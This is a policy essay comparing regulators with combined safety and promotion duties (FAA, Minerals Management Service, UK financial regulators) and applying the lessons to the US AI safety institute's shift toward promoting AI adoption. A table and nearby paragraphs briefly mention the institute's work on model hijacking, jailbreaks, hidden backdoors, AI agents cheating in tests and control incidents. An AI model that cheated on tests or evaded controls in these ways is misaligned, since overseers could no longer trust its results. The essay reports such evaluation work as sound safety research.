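The FAA's duties to promote aviation and to keep it safe could conflict whenever a safety rule was expensive. In 1988 a shipment of chemicals caught fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines flight to Nashville. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged the FAA to require fire detectors and extinguishing systems in such holds. The FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. The effect of the promotional duty is hard to isolate, because every regulator has to weigh costs against lives, and one with no duty to promote aviation might have reached the same conclusion.

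On 11 May 1996 a fire in a cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had shipped old oxygen generators, which become very hot when triggered, without safety caps. The Safety Board blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA, which had not required fire detectors or extinguishers in such holds. It also criticised the FAA's supervision of ValuJet, a low-cost airline that had grown very quickly. Transport officials publicly vouched for the airline in the days after the crash, but the FAA grounded it five weeks later.

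That October, Congress changed the FAA's mandate in a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety and security the agency's highest priorities and removed "promoting" from its list of aims, but kept a duty to encourage and develop civil aviation. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote that they meant to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organisation or functions. A 1998 rule requiring fire detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds did more to address the cause of the crash.

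Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, a long-standing practice that Congress had pressed it to expand. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without making this clear to the FAA staff who reviewed it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

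The evidence fits better with the, view that the FAA's mandate mattered little and that its real weakness was its dependence on Boeing for staff time and technical knowledge than with the view that the 1996 reform failed because it left the duty to encourage aviation in place. All but one of the main errors depended on what Boeing knew and the FAA did not. The exception was the decision to let the aircraft fly after the first crash, when the agency already had the relevant estimate. Reluctance to ground an important American product may have contributed to that decision, but so may confidence that pilots could handle the fault once they knew about it.

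Congress's next reform, in December 2020, addressed these working arrangements by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems, giving the FAA a say over which company employees act on its behalf, and protecting those employees from pressure by their managers. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators again criticised the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing.

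Despite the FAA's failures, American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while the agency still had a duty to encourage aviation. Airlines lose customers when aircraft crash, and investigators can usually find the cause, so both companies and officials have strong reasons to learn from accidents. Those reasons would be weaker in an industry whose harms fell mostly on people other than its customers, or were hard to trace.

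### The Minerals Management Service

In the early 1980s, one agency of the US Interior Department sold offshore drilling leases while another supervised the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. An independent commission found that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because oil companies took oil without reporting it. The two agencies also duplicated each other's work and fought over jurisdiction. To fix these problems, the interior secretary, James Watt, created the Minerals Management Service in 1982. It was responsible for collecting revenue from drilling on land and at sea, and for leasing and regulating offshore sites.

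Some of these jobs were largely separate in practice. Carrigan's dissertation (2012) shows that the revenue division employed accountants and auditors, mainly near Denver, while the offshore division employed engineers and scientists, mainly along the Gulf of Mexico. The two divisions had so little contact that when oil companies corrected their production figures, offshore staff did not tell the people checking the payments. Within the offshore division, however, the staff who planned and sold leases worked closely with those responsible for safety.

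On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators had already found that staff in the revenue division of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. A report published a month after the explosion found that the agency's safety inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, including hunting and fishing trips, until 2007. Many inspectors had worked for the companies they inspected and had grown up with those companies' employees. Critics concluded that the agency had an interest in leaving drillers alone because it earned money from drilling.

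Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced in May 2010 that he would divide the Minerals Management Service in three. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. A year later, leasing and safety each moved to its own new bureau.

Carrigan argues that this split rested on a wrong diagnosis, at least as far as revenue was concerned. He gives several reasons:

- The safety inspectors and the revenue collectors worked in different places, on different computer systems, and had little to do with each other.
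- Before 2010, most of the criticism from Congress and its auditors concerned poor revenue collection. If the agency had been sacrificing safety to collect revenue, it should have collected it better.
- The agency could pay for part of its offshore work with rent from leases, which critics called an incentive to be lax. But this money came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance.
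- Congress and successive presidents wanted more drilling. In 2006 Congress told the agency to offer more than eight million acres in the Gulf for lease within a year, and from the mid-1990s until the disaster it held no hearings focused on the agency's safety regulation.

A separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians, and public opinion had also shifted toward economic growth. According to Gallup polls that Carrigan cites, Americans who put the environment before growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one in 1991. By early 2010, slightly more put growth first.

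The argument about revenue is persuasive. The gifts to inspectors don't refute it, since they came from friendships in a small industry and an inspector at a safety-only agency could have accepted them too. But some of Carrigan's own figures support a different criticism of combined mandates. Until the late 1990s, every extra $1 million for revenue collection went along with about $2 million less for the offshore division. Carrigan takes this as a sign that the divisions competed for money instead of working together to maximise revenue, but such competition is also what critics mean by dilution. From 1996 to 2009, the budgets for leasing and for assessing oil reserves grew by 3.7% a year, and the budget for safety regulation by 2.3%. Politicians who wanted more drilling could shift the balance of spending inside one division without announcing a cutback on safety.

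Carrigan's case is weaker on leasing and safety. He accepts that a separate bureau might protect officials from some political pressure but doubts it could have resisted such a united demand for oil. He also expected the split to bring back the poor coordination seen before 1982.

The Trump administration reversed that part of the reform in July 2026, when the Interior Department merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, criticizes the duplication of managers and computer systems. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies rather than to the old agency's structure, and it keeps the stricter safety rules adopted since. The merger ends the separation of leasing from safety, which had the better justification, and keeps revenue collection separate, which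 Carrigan found least necessary.

Interior's account of the disaster is incomplete. Reviews by the department and by a presidential commission recommended separating safety from lease sales (E&E News, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Juliette Kayyem, who helped to lead the response to the spill, told E&E News that in a combined body the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm". Two days before the order, senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The new agency's director must report on its safety and inspection programme by July 2027. Accidents are too rare to show within a few years whether a reform has worked, so changes in inspections, penalties and staff numbers would be better early evidence.

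### Ranked objectives at the UK financial regulators

The Financial Services Authority, which supervised Britain's banks before the 2008 crisis, had to take account of the country's competitive position, but only as one of several principles. The Treasury later attributed the authority's light-touch approach partly to excessive concern for competitiveness, and Parliament left the duty out when it replaced the authority in 2013.

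Parliament revived the idea ten years later as a stronger legal duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gives the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) a secondary objective to support the competitiveness and medium- to long-term growth of the British economy. They must advance it as far as reasonably possible while pursuing their main objectives. The FCA's main objectives are to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition. The PRA's are to keep banks and insurers sound and to protect insurance policyholders.

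How much this changes depends on how strictly officials apply the ranking. Suppose a regulator can choose between three rules and scores each for protection and for growth:

| Rule | Protection | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 88 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 60 |

A regulator that weights protection and growth equally would choose C, which has the highest total. If it ranks protection strictly first, it would choose A, because growth can only break ties. If it treats any protection score above 85 as good enough, it would choose B. Most people would probably prefer B, but someone has to set the threshold, and a government that wants growth can press for a lower one without changing the law.

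In January 2025 the PRA postponed new international rules on bank capital by a year, to January 2027. It cited competitiveness and growth, as well as uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the rules. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, so the decision gave the secondary objective some weight on a central safety matter. But the PRA did not abandon the standards, and a delay is easier to reverse than a permanently weaker rule.

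Neither regulator can readily show how much its rules add to national growth, so their published measures rely heavily on what they control, such as how quickly they decide applications from firms. In July 2025 the government announced shorter deadlines for these decisions, including four months instead of six for a complete application from a new firm. The multitask model predicts that people will put more effort into whatever others can easily count, such as speed. Staff may therefore check applications less thoroughly, and a legal ranking does little to prevent this unless someone also monitors the quality of the decisions.

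In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee's *Growing pains* (2025) assessed almost two years of the new objective and found too little change. The committee criticised the regulators' risk-averse culture and disproportionate capital requirements, according to Freshfields (2025), a law firm. It also found that the regulators "do not have a clear understanding of the cumulative burden of regulation", as quoted in City AM's *City regulators' growth mandate 'pointless' without major reform*. The committee called for cultural change and a more proportionate approach to different firms. But it acknowledged that the objective had made regulators consider the wider effects of their work, according to *House of Lords committee publishes report on barriers to growth and competitiveness* (2025) by A&O Shearman, another law firm.

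The committee welcomed the government's first steps but formally challenged the Treasury's reply in October 2025 (A&O Shearman, *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth*, 2025). The Lords debated the report in March 2026.

The complaint that regulators remained too cautious is only mild evidence that the ranking protected their main objectives, because the committee set out to examine support for growth and had less reason to look for damage to consumers or banks. Three years without a banking crisis also prove little, since rules can take a decade to cause one. The inquiry does show that a ranked mandate may not end the disagreement, because when regulators keep putting the second goal behind the first, its supporters treat that as the regulator's failure and ask for stronger measures.

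### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Case histories can't show whether combined agencies usually do badly, so Carrigan used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to grade almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Examiners assessed each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, but Carrigan took only the grades for results, which reflect how far a programme met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, giving better-funded programmes more weight. He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

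| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

These averages might differ for reasons unrelated to the mandate, so Carrigan also estimated the equation

score = *a* + *b* × combined + *c* × politics + *d* × log(funding) + error

where "combined" equals 1 for a multiple-purpose regulator and 0 for any other agency, and "politics" measures how conservative experts consider the agency. He found *b* to be −9.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to −2. It was also −9.5 when he compared agencies within the same government department.

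The gap is substantial, at about half a standard deviation, but the scores overlap considerably, so a combined mandate makes good performance less likely without ruling it out. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen multiple-purpose regulator has about a 37% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen agency of another type.

Multiple-purpose regulators did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and the rest of their programmes (48.2), which does not fit the usual explanation that such agencies neglect safety for their other work. Confusion about goals explains only a little of the performance gap between these agencies and others. In staff surveys, 29% of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at other agencies. When Carrigan accounted for this difference, the performance gap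 shrank by 14%. He suspects that much of the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating tasks, which grows when an agency separates its divisions to keep their goals from clashing.

The grades may reflect political bias. The Bush administration's budget office produced them, and moderately conservative agencies scored about 11 points higher than moderately liberal ones, a larger difference than the effect of a combined mandate. Carrigan's equation adjusts for agency ideology, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the experts' ratings. The grades also don't show whether an agency's goals were good. The Cato Institute's review of *Structured to Fail?* points out that a heavy-handed regulator could score well for efficiently destroying an industry. Seven years of grades also wouldn't reveal the risk of a very rare disaster.

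Most importantly, the mandates were not assigned at random. Congress may be more likely to give one agency several jobs when those jobs are closely connected and difficult, in which case separate agencies might have done even worse. Carrigan also considers the reverse, that politicians break up agencies because they perform badly. That would remove some of the worst cases from the data and make combined mandates look better than they are.

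In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies. An agency that both inspects a company and helps it expand has a conflict that an agency with two unrelated sets of clients does not.

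### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Famous failures make combined mandates look worse than they are, because people ask about an agency's structure mainly after a disaster. Of the 49 agencies in Carrigan's sample that regulated anything, 38 also did other work. If combined mandates had no effect and the agencies oversaw equally dangerous activities, about 78% of regulatory disasters would still happen at agencies with combined mandates. A list of disasters at such agencies is therefore weak evidence against combined mandates unless it makes up more than 78% of all regulatory disasters.

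These agencies also had powers that most AI safety institutes lack. The Atomic Energy Commission could approve a reactor too early, and the FAA could let an unsafe aircraft keep flying. An institute that cannot license or ban a model cannot make the same mistake, but it can choose easier tests, delay a report or give its best staff other work. Outsiders would find these harder to notice than a bad permit.

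The closest counterpart to an advisory AI safety institute is the Atomic Energy Commission's expert panel, which examined reactor designs and gave advice but could not stop a project. In 1956 the panel gave a clear warning about a reactor, but the commission wanted it built and controlled who could read the warning. Many AI institutes similarly belong to a ministry or agency responsible for economic growth, so taking adoption work away from the institute would not remove the parent body's conflict of interest. Congress responded in the panel's case by giving it a basis in law and having its reports published. That remedy suits an advisory body better than separating promotion from regulation, because an advisory body has no regulatory powers to separate.

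Most institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models and for information about how they work, much as the FAA depended on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. Testers could still miss what a developer had left out, even if their mandate put safety first. Disclosure rules would help more, as would enough expert staff to recognise when something is missing.

It is unclear whether Carrigan's penalty applies to bodies that do research and testing. Agencies that combined research programmes with other kinds of programme scored 0.7 points higher than other agencies, well within the margin of error of about nine points either way. Agencies that combined direct services by federal employees with other work scored 11 points lower. An institute that publishes research and test results may resemble the first group, and one that also sends staff to help public bodies deploy AI may resemble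 the second. But these categories are broad, and very few of the agencies in them resemble an AI institute.

Carrigan's later finding about conflicting stances is a better guide to which adoption work to avoid. It counts against promoting the exports of a developer whose models the institute tests, but not against helping hospitals choose between models. Helping hospitals could still leave the institute short of staff, however.

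Ranked objectives would need a different form in an AI safety institute than in a financial regulator. A regulator can apply a ranking each time it writes a rule, by asking whether a version that is better for growth would weaken protection. An institute writes few binding rules, and its goals compete mainly for staff, computing time and the director's attention. If a clause only named safety as the primary objective, the director could still decide how much testing is enough. A more useful clause might forbid adoption projects from delaying a planned evaluation or using staff and money reserved for safety, and require the institute to publish how it divided staff and money between safety and adoption.

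## The United States: from AI Safety Institute to a center for innovation and standards

The US institute has had three names since 2023, but it has stayed inside NIST, kept a small staff and run much the same kinds of tests. It took on promotional tasks in June 2025, so comparing its work before and after that date is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a combined mandate weakens safety work. The testing continued, and more developers agreed to give the institute access to their models. However, it stopped publishing full evaluations of individual American models, and in June 2026 the White House reportedly restricted its publications further. That restriction seems to have come from a dispute over secrecy and control, not from the institute's role in promoting adoption.

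### Three names and their tasks

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) describes the institute's two premises as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Its core missions were to develop standard metrics for the most advanced models, coordinate with other countries on reducing risks, and improve the science of testing for safety. The institute's 2024 vision document described adoption as an expected result of trust but did not make promoting adoption one of the institute's tasks.

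In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. The new body would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. It would also be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

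The institute took its present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order changed the term used by the whole federal government from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term "more aspirational than accurate". The institute's tasks stayed essentially the same, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the important change of mandate was the one in 2025.

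| Area | AI Safety Institute | Tasks since June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement and guidance | Metrics for advanced models and the science of safety testing | Guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, but with a focus on security |
| Tests of models | Tests under voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests for national security risks | Kept, but limited to "demonstrable" risks |
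| Other federal agencies | Joint taskforce on national security risks | Joint development and running of evaluations | Kept |
| Other countries | Coordination on reducing risks | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation and pursuit of US dominance in standards | Replaced |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate task | Search for hidden backdoors, other security flaws and foreign influence | Added |
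| International competition | No separate task | Comparison of American and foreign systems, and of how widely people adopt the foreign ones | Added |

The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that no model has yet shown. NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks. Loss of control over AI is not among them, but the list is open-ended, and the institute helped write guidance on control incidents in October 2026.

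Of the institute's tasks, opposing foreign regulation most clearly promotes industry. In the official text, it replaces coordination on reducing risks, but the institute still belongs to the international network and runs joint tests with its British counterpart.

The text does not include promoting AI adoption in the United States among the institute's tasks. It uses the word "adoption" only once, in the task of assessing the adoption of foreign AI systems. The domestic adoption role comes from later policy documents, mainly America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. None of these tasks is set by statute, so a future commerce secretary could change them without congressional approval.

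### Adoption as the first focus area

The Action Plan contains more than 90 recommendations and directly names NIST in over 25 of them, according to the March 2026 presentation by NIST. The presentation listed the institute's focus areas in this order:

1. support the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
2. shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
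3. track competition between the United States and China
4. support the secure deployment of American AI
5. protect American AI from adversaries

Adoption fills the first two places on the slide's list and the word "safety" does not appear, but the order of a list is weak evidence of how employees spend their time. The same presentation listed four kinds of testing: general capabilities; dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology; rapid tests of Chinese models; and the security of AI agents. The institute also chairs a taskforce on national security risks whose members include the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Much of its adoption work, such as helping with federal purchasing and investigating barriers to AI use in hospitals and schools, applies its testing skills to new questions.

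Some projects serve both goals. Agreements with outside organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, can give the institute private benchmarks and data on how AI is spreading. The institute also plans guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of another model. Preventing distillation could stop others from copying a dangerous capability without its safeguards, but it would also protect developers from cheaper rivals.

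NIST made a similar change to the group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises it. In May 2026 it renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the group would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. The group's new aims include investing in AI-enabled science and promoting the use of American AI.

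The consortium's six task groups focus more on risk than its aims do. One will help write draft standards for testing, and another will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, whose work had evidently lapsed along with most of the consortium's. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

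FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public records of the earlier group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, although that group had grown to about 280 members. It is therefore hard to tell whether the new aims have displaced safety work in the consortium.

Members of the renamed consortium must agree to limit their public statements about it to a set text. The text says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or endorse any product, which should stop companies from presenting membership as a safety certificate. But the limit also prevents members from publicly criticising how the consortium works, and NIST asks members who plan an opinion article to submit a draft for clearance. Outsiders may therefore hear little about any conflict between the consortium's safety work and its promotional aims.

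### Money, staff and access

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2026. The institute can also spend half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund this year, which brings its funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer calculates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one because it leaves out the loan.

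These amounts do not suggest that the government cut the institute's total funding when it changed the mandate. They are broadly in line with the America First Policy Institute's estimate of $30 million since the institute's founding. The adoption role also did not attract much new money, although the argument from political survival predicts that it would. The institute has more tasks to pay for, so safety work may receive a smaller share, but checking this would require a breakdown of spending and staff time by task.

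Staffing also seems to have changed little. The institute had more than two dozen employees in early 2025, and the America First Policy Institute later counted 20 to 30. The worst threat to staffing and the director's departure both came before the change of mandate, so they can't be blamed on adoption work. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) cited February 2025 reports that the government planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees across NIST, including many at the institute. Fortune (2025) noted that the director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

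The institute has since struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The institute still had no permanent leader in November. But it kept respected safety specialists, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

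The institute had model-access agreements with two developers before June 2025 and with five by May 2026. According to the March presentation, such agreements let the institute attack a model in ways that the developer's terms of service would normally forbid. The institute shares its results with the developer in confidence, to help improve the model's safeguards.

This improvement is consistent with the theory that developers prefer to cooperate with a body that also supports their industry, but companies may also have been responding to the prospect of regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the three new agreements came a day after news that the administration might tighten its oversight of AI models. Companies that expected stricter rules had a reason to cooperate voluntarily, whatever they thought of the institute's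 mandate.

In September 2025, three months after the change of mandate, NIST (2025) announced that the institute had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security flaws in their systems. The British institute also took part. Both companies described improvements they had made as a result.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one. The British institute's larger budget could explain the difference. The American institute may also have reported flaws that the companies did not credit to it.

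The institute has little influence over how the government uses its test results. It seems to have tested at least one of Mythos and Fable a few days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on that model's capabilities. Yet Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. More safety testing would not have given the institute more influence, because nobody had to act on the results.

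### What the institute published

The largest change is in the institute's public evaluations. The table compares its main published work before and after June 2025.

| Type of work | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations of individual American models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | None |
| Evaluations of Chinese models | None | Several DeepSeek models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
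| Research on AI agents | Experiments on hijacking | Research on cheating in tests, and a system that searches for new attacks |
| Guidance for developers | Two drafts on managing misuse | Practices for handling control incidents |
| Guidance for evaluators | None as a separate document | Publications on benchmarks, statistics, monitoring and uplift |

The reports on Chinese models still include American ones, but mainly for comparison. A hospital or company that wants to know whether an American model is safe learns much less from these comparisons than it would from a full evaluation of that model.

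The new mandate, which includes assessing foreign systems, explains part of the shift. The Action Plan also calls for evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Another possible reason is that Chinese models are easier to report on publicly. Anyone can download and test the leading ones, while the institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model and has promised to share the results in confidence. The lack of public reports on American models therefore does not show that the institute neglects them, and Transformer's sources say that it still tests them.

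CAISI's promotional role does not seem to have distorted its evaluations of Chinese models, since the findings were not flattering to American developers. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

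In the security tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than the other Chinese models in the comparison, according to NIST (2026). But NIST warned that people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards. An organisation trying only to discourage the use of Chinese AI could have left out the favourable comparison. Still, honest reports can give a one-sided picture if they cover only one country's models.

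Some of the reports on Chinese models are also safety work. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities after its release on 16 July 2026, while Moonshot was planning to make it downloadable by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An early warning could help defenders prepare before attackers could run the model without supervision.

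The institute's guidance changed too. In 2024 it drafted advice for developers on preventing the misuse of their models. The software industry's trade association, SIIA, took part in the consultation with its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). A second draft followed, but NIST's list of the institute's news does not show a final version. Early in 2026 the institute turned to advice for people who run tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, NIST sought comments on ways to make results valid, transparent and reproducible.

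This shifted the institute's focus from what developers should do to how evaluators should measure. Better measurement helps both safety testers and buyers, but it does not determine when a model is too dangerous for a developer to release. The institute returned to the subject of risk in the autumn, with voluntary practices for handling control incidents and the draft on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

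Judging by the summaries in NIST's list, only two of about sixteen entries since June 2025 are mainly about adoption: the agreement on federal purchasing and the standards initiative for AI agents. The list is incomplete, and counting entries treats a news item the same as months of laboratory work, but nothing in it suggests that support for adoption has displaced testing. The new focus on China has changed the institute's published work more than support for adoption has.

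### The instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later events support the report. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the institute resume publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November the Associated Press wrote that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

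That description is too broad. The institute released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. Its news list also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and the autumn guidance followed. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the instruction as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models. The pause may therefore have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have allowed exceptions.

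The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, helps to develop the tests, but the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

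The order does not assign the institute a role by name. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the institute had to take down the announcement of its new agreements with developers while the White House worked on the order. The administration seems to have been deciding which agency should examine the most powerful models and how much the public should know about them. Even a safety-only institute would have been vulnerable to those decisions.

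The timing also suggests that the adoption role is unlikely to have caused the pause. Adoption was already at the top of the institute's list in March, and the institute still published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. Publishing evaluations also supports adoption, so the pause worked against one of the institute's adoption tasks as well as its safety work. Budd made a related argument when he called for publication to resume to maintain America's competitive edge.

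The White House also withheld information about AI testing. It finished the voluntary testing scheme in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to release key documents about the scheme to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which does not have the institute's mandate to promote adoption.

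However, a wish to protect the industry could have contributed. A public report of a dangerous flaw in an American model would embarrass its developer and could hurt exports. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings to please technology companies. There is no public evidence that this has happened. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, even though it might benefit if flaws in its models went unreported.

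The pause also cannot explain why the institute had published no full evaluation of an individual American model in the preceding year. Its promotional tasks or the confidentiality of its agreements might explain this. Publishing the date, subject and general conclusion of every evaluation would help distinguish between these explanations without revealing how to misuse a model.

The institute's independence has since weakened further. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Supporters think closer ties could bring the institute more prominence and money. But a president's staff can have political reasons to hide bad news, and an informal arrangement leaves no clear record of who made a decision.

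### What Congress could change

People disagreed about the 2025 renaming from the start. Carvão and colleagues saw it as a move from reducing long-term risks to prioritising speed and competitiveness, and argued that the government had ignored public opinion. Among the 10,068 comments on the Action Plan that they analysed, close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development. People who choose to comment on a government plan are not a representative sample, so these figures are better evidence of how organised groups differed than of what most Americans wanted.

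Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the renaming as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The later record supports him on testing but the critics on foreign regulation. Carvão and colleagues wanted national security, public safety and innovation to be "co-equal partners". That would give safety more weight than the 2025 text does, but it would not settle which goal takes priority when they conflict.

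The proposal furthest along in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would write the institute into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That vote is the last known step, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

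Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment raising the amount to $100 million a year but withdrew it, and the committee's chairman promised to help find the right figure later. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money.

A legal basis would make the institute harder to abolish or neglect, and stable funding could help it recruit. But a legal basis alone would not stop the White House from blocking a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to protect the institute's right to publish or require regular reports, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission's expert panel.

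The bill also calls for a study of moving the institute out of NIST, to another part of the Commerce Department or a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department because Commerce's primary mission is economic growth. Leaving Commerce would address the conflict between that mission and the institute's safety work, which would remain if only the institute's mandate changed. But other departments have conflicts too. The War Department, for example, buys AI systems and might want to keep their flaws secret.

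A draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further by authorising $100 million, moving the institute out of NIST and having it license private organisations that audit AI developers. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats considered that part too broad, so the draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

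*Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), in the free-market Manhattan Institute's *City Journal*, argues that the center has the right focus but needs more capacity. The gap with Britain supports the call for more capacity. The case for keeping the whole mission is weaker, because opposing foreign regulation uses the center's limited expertise without improving its tests.

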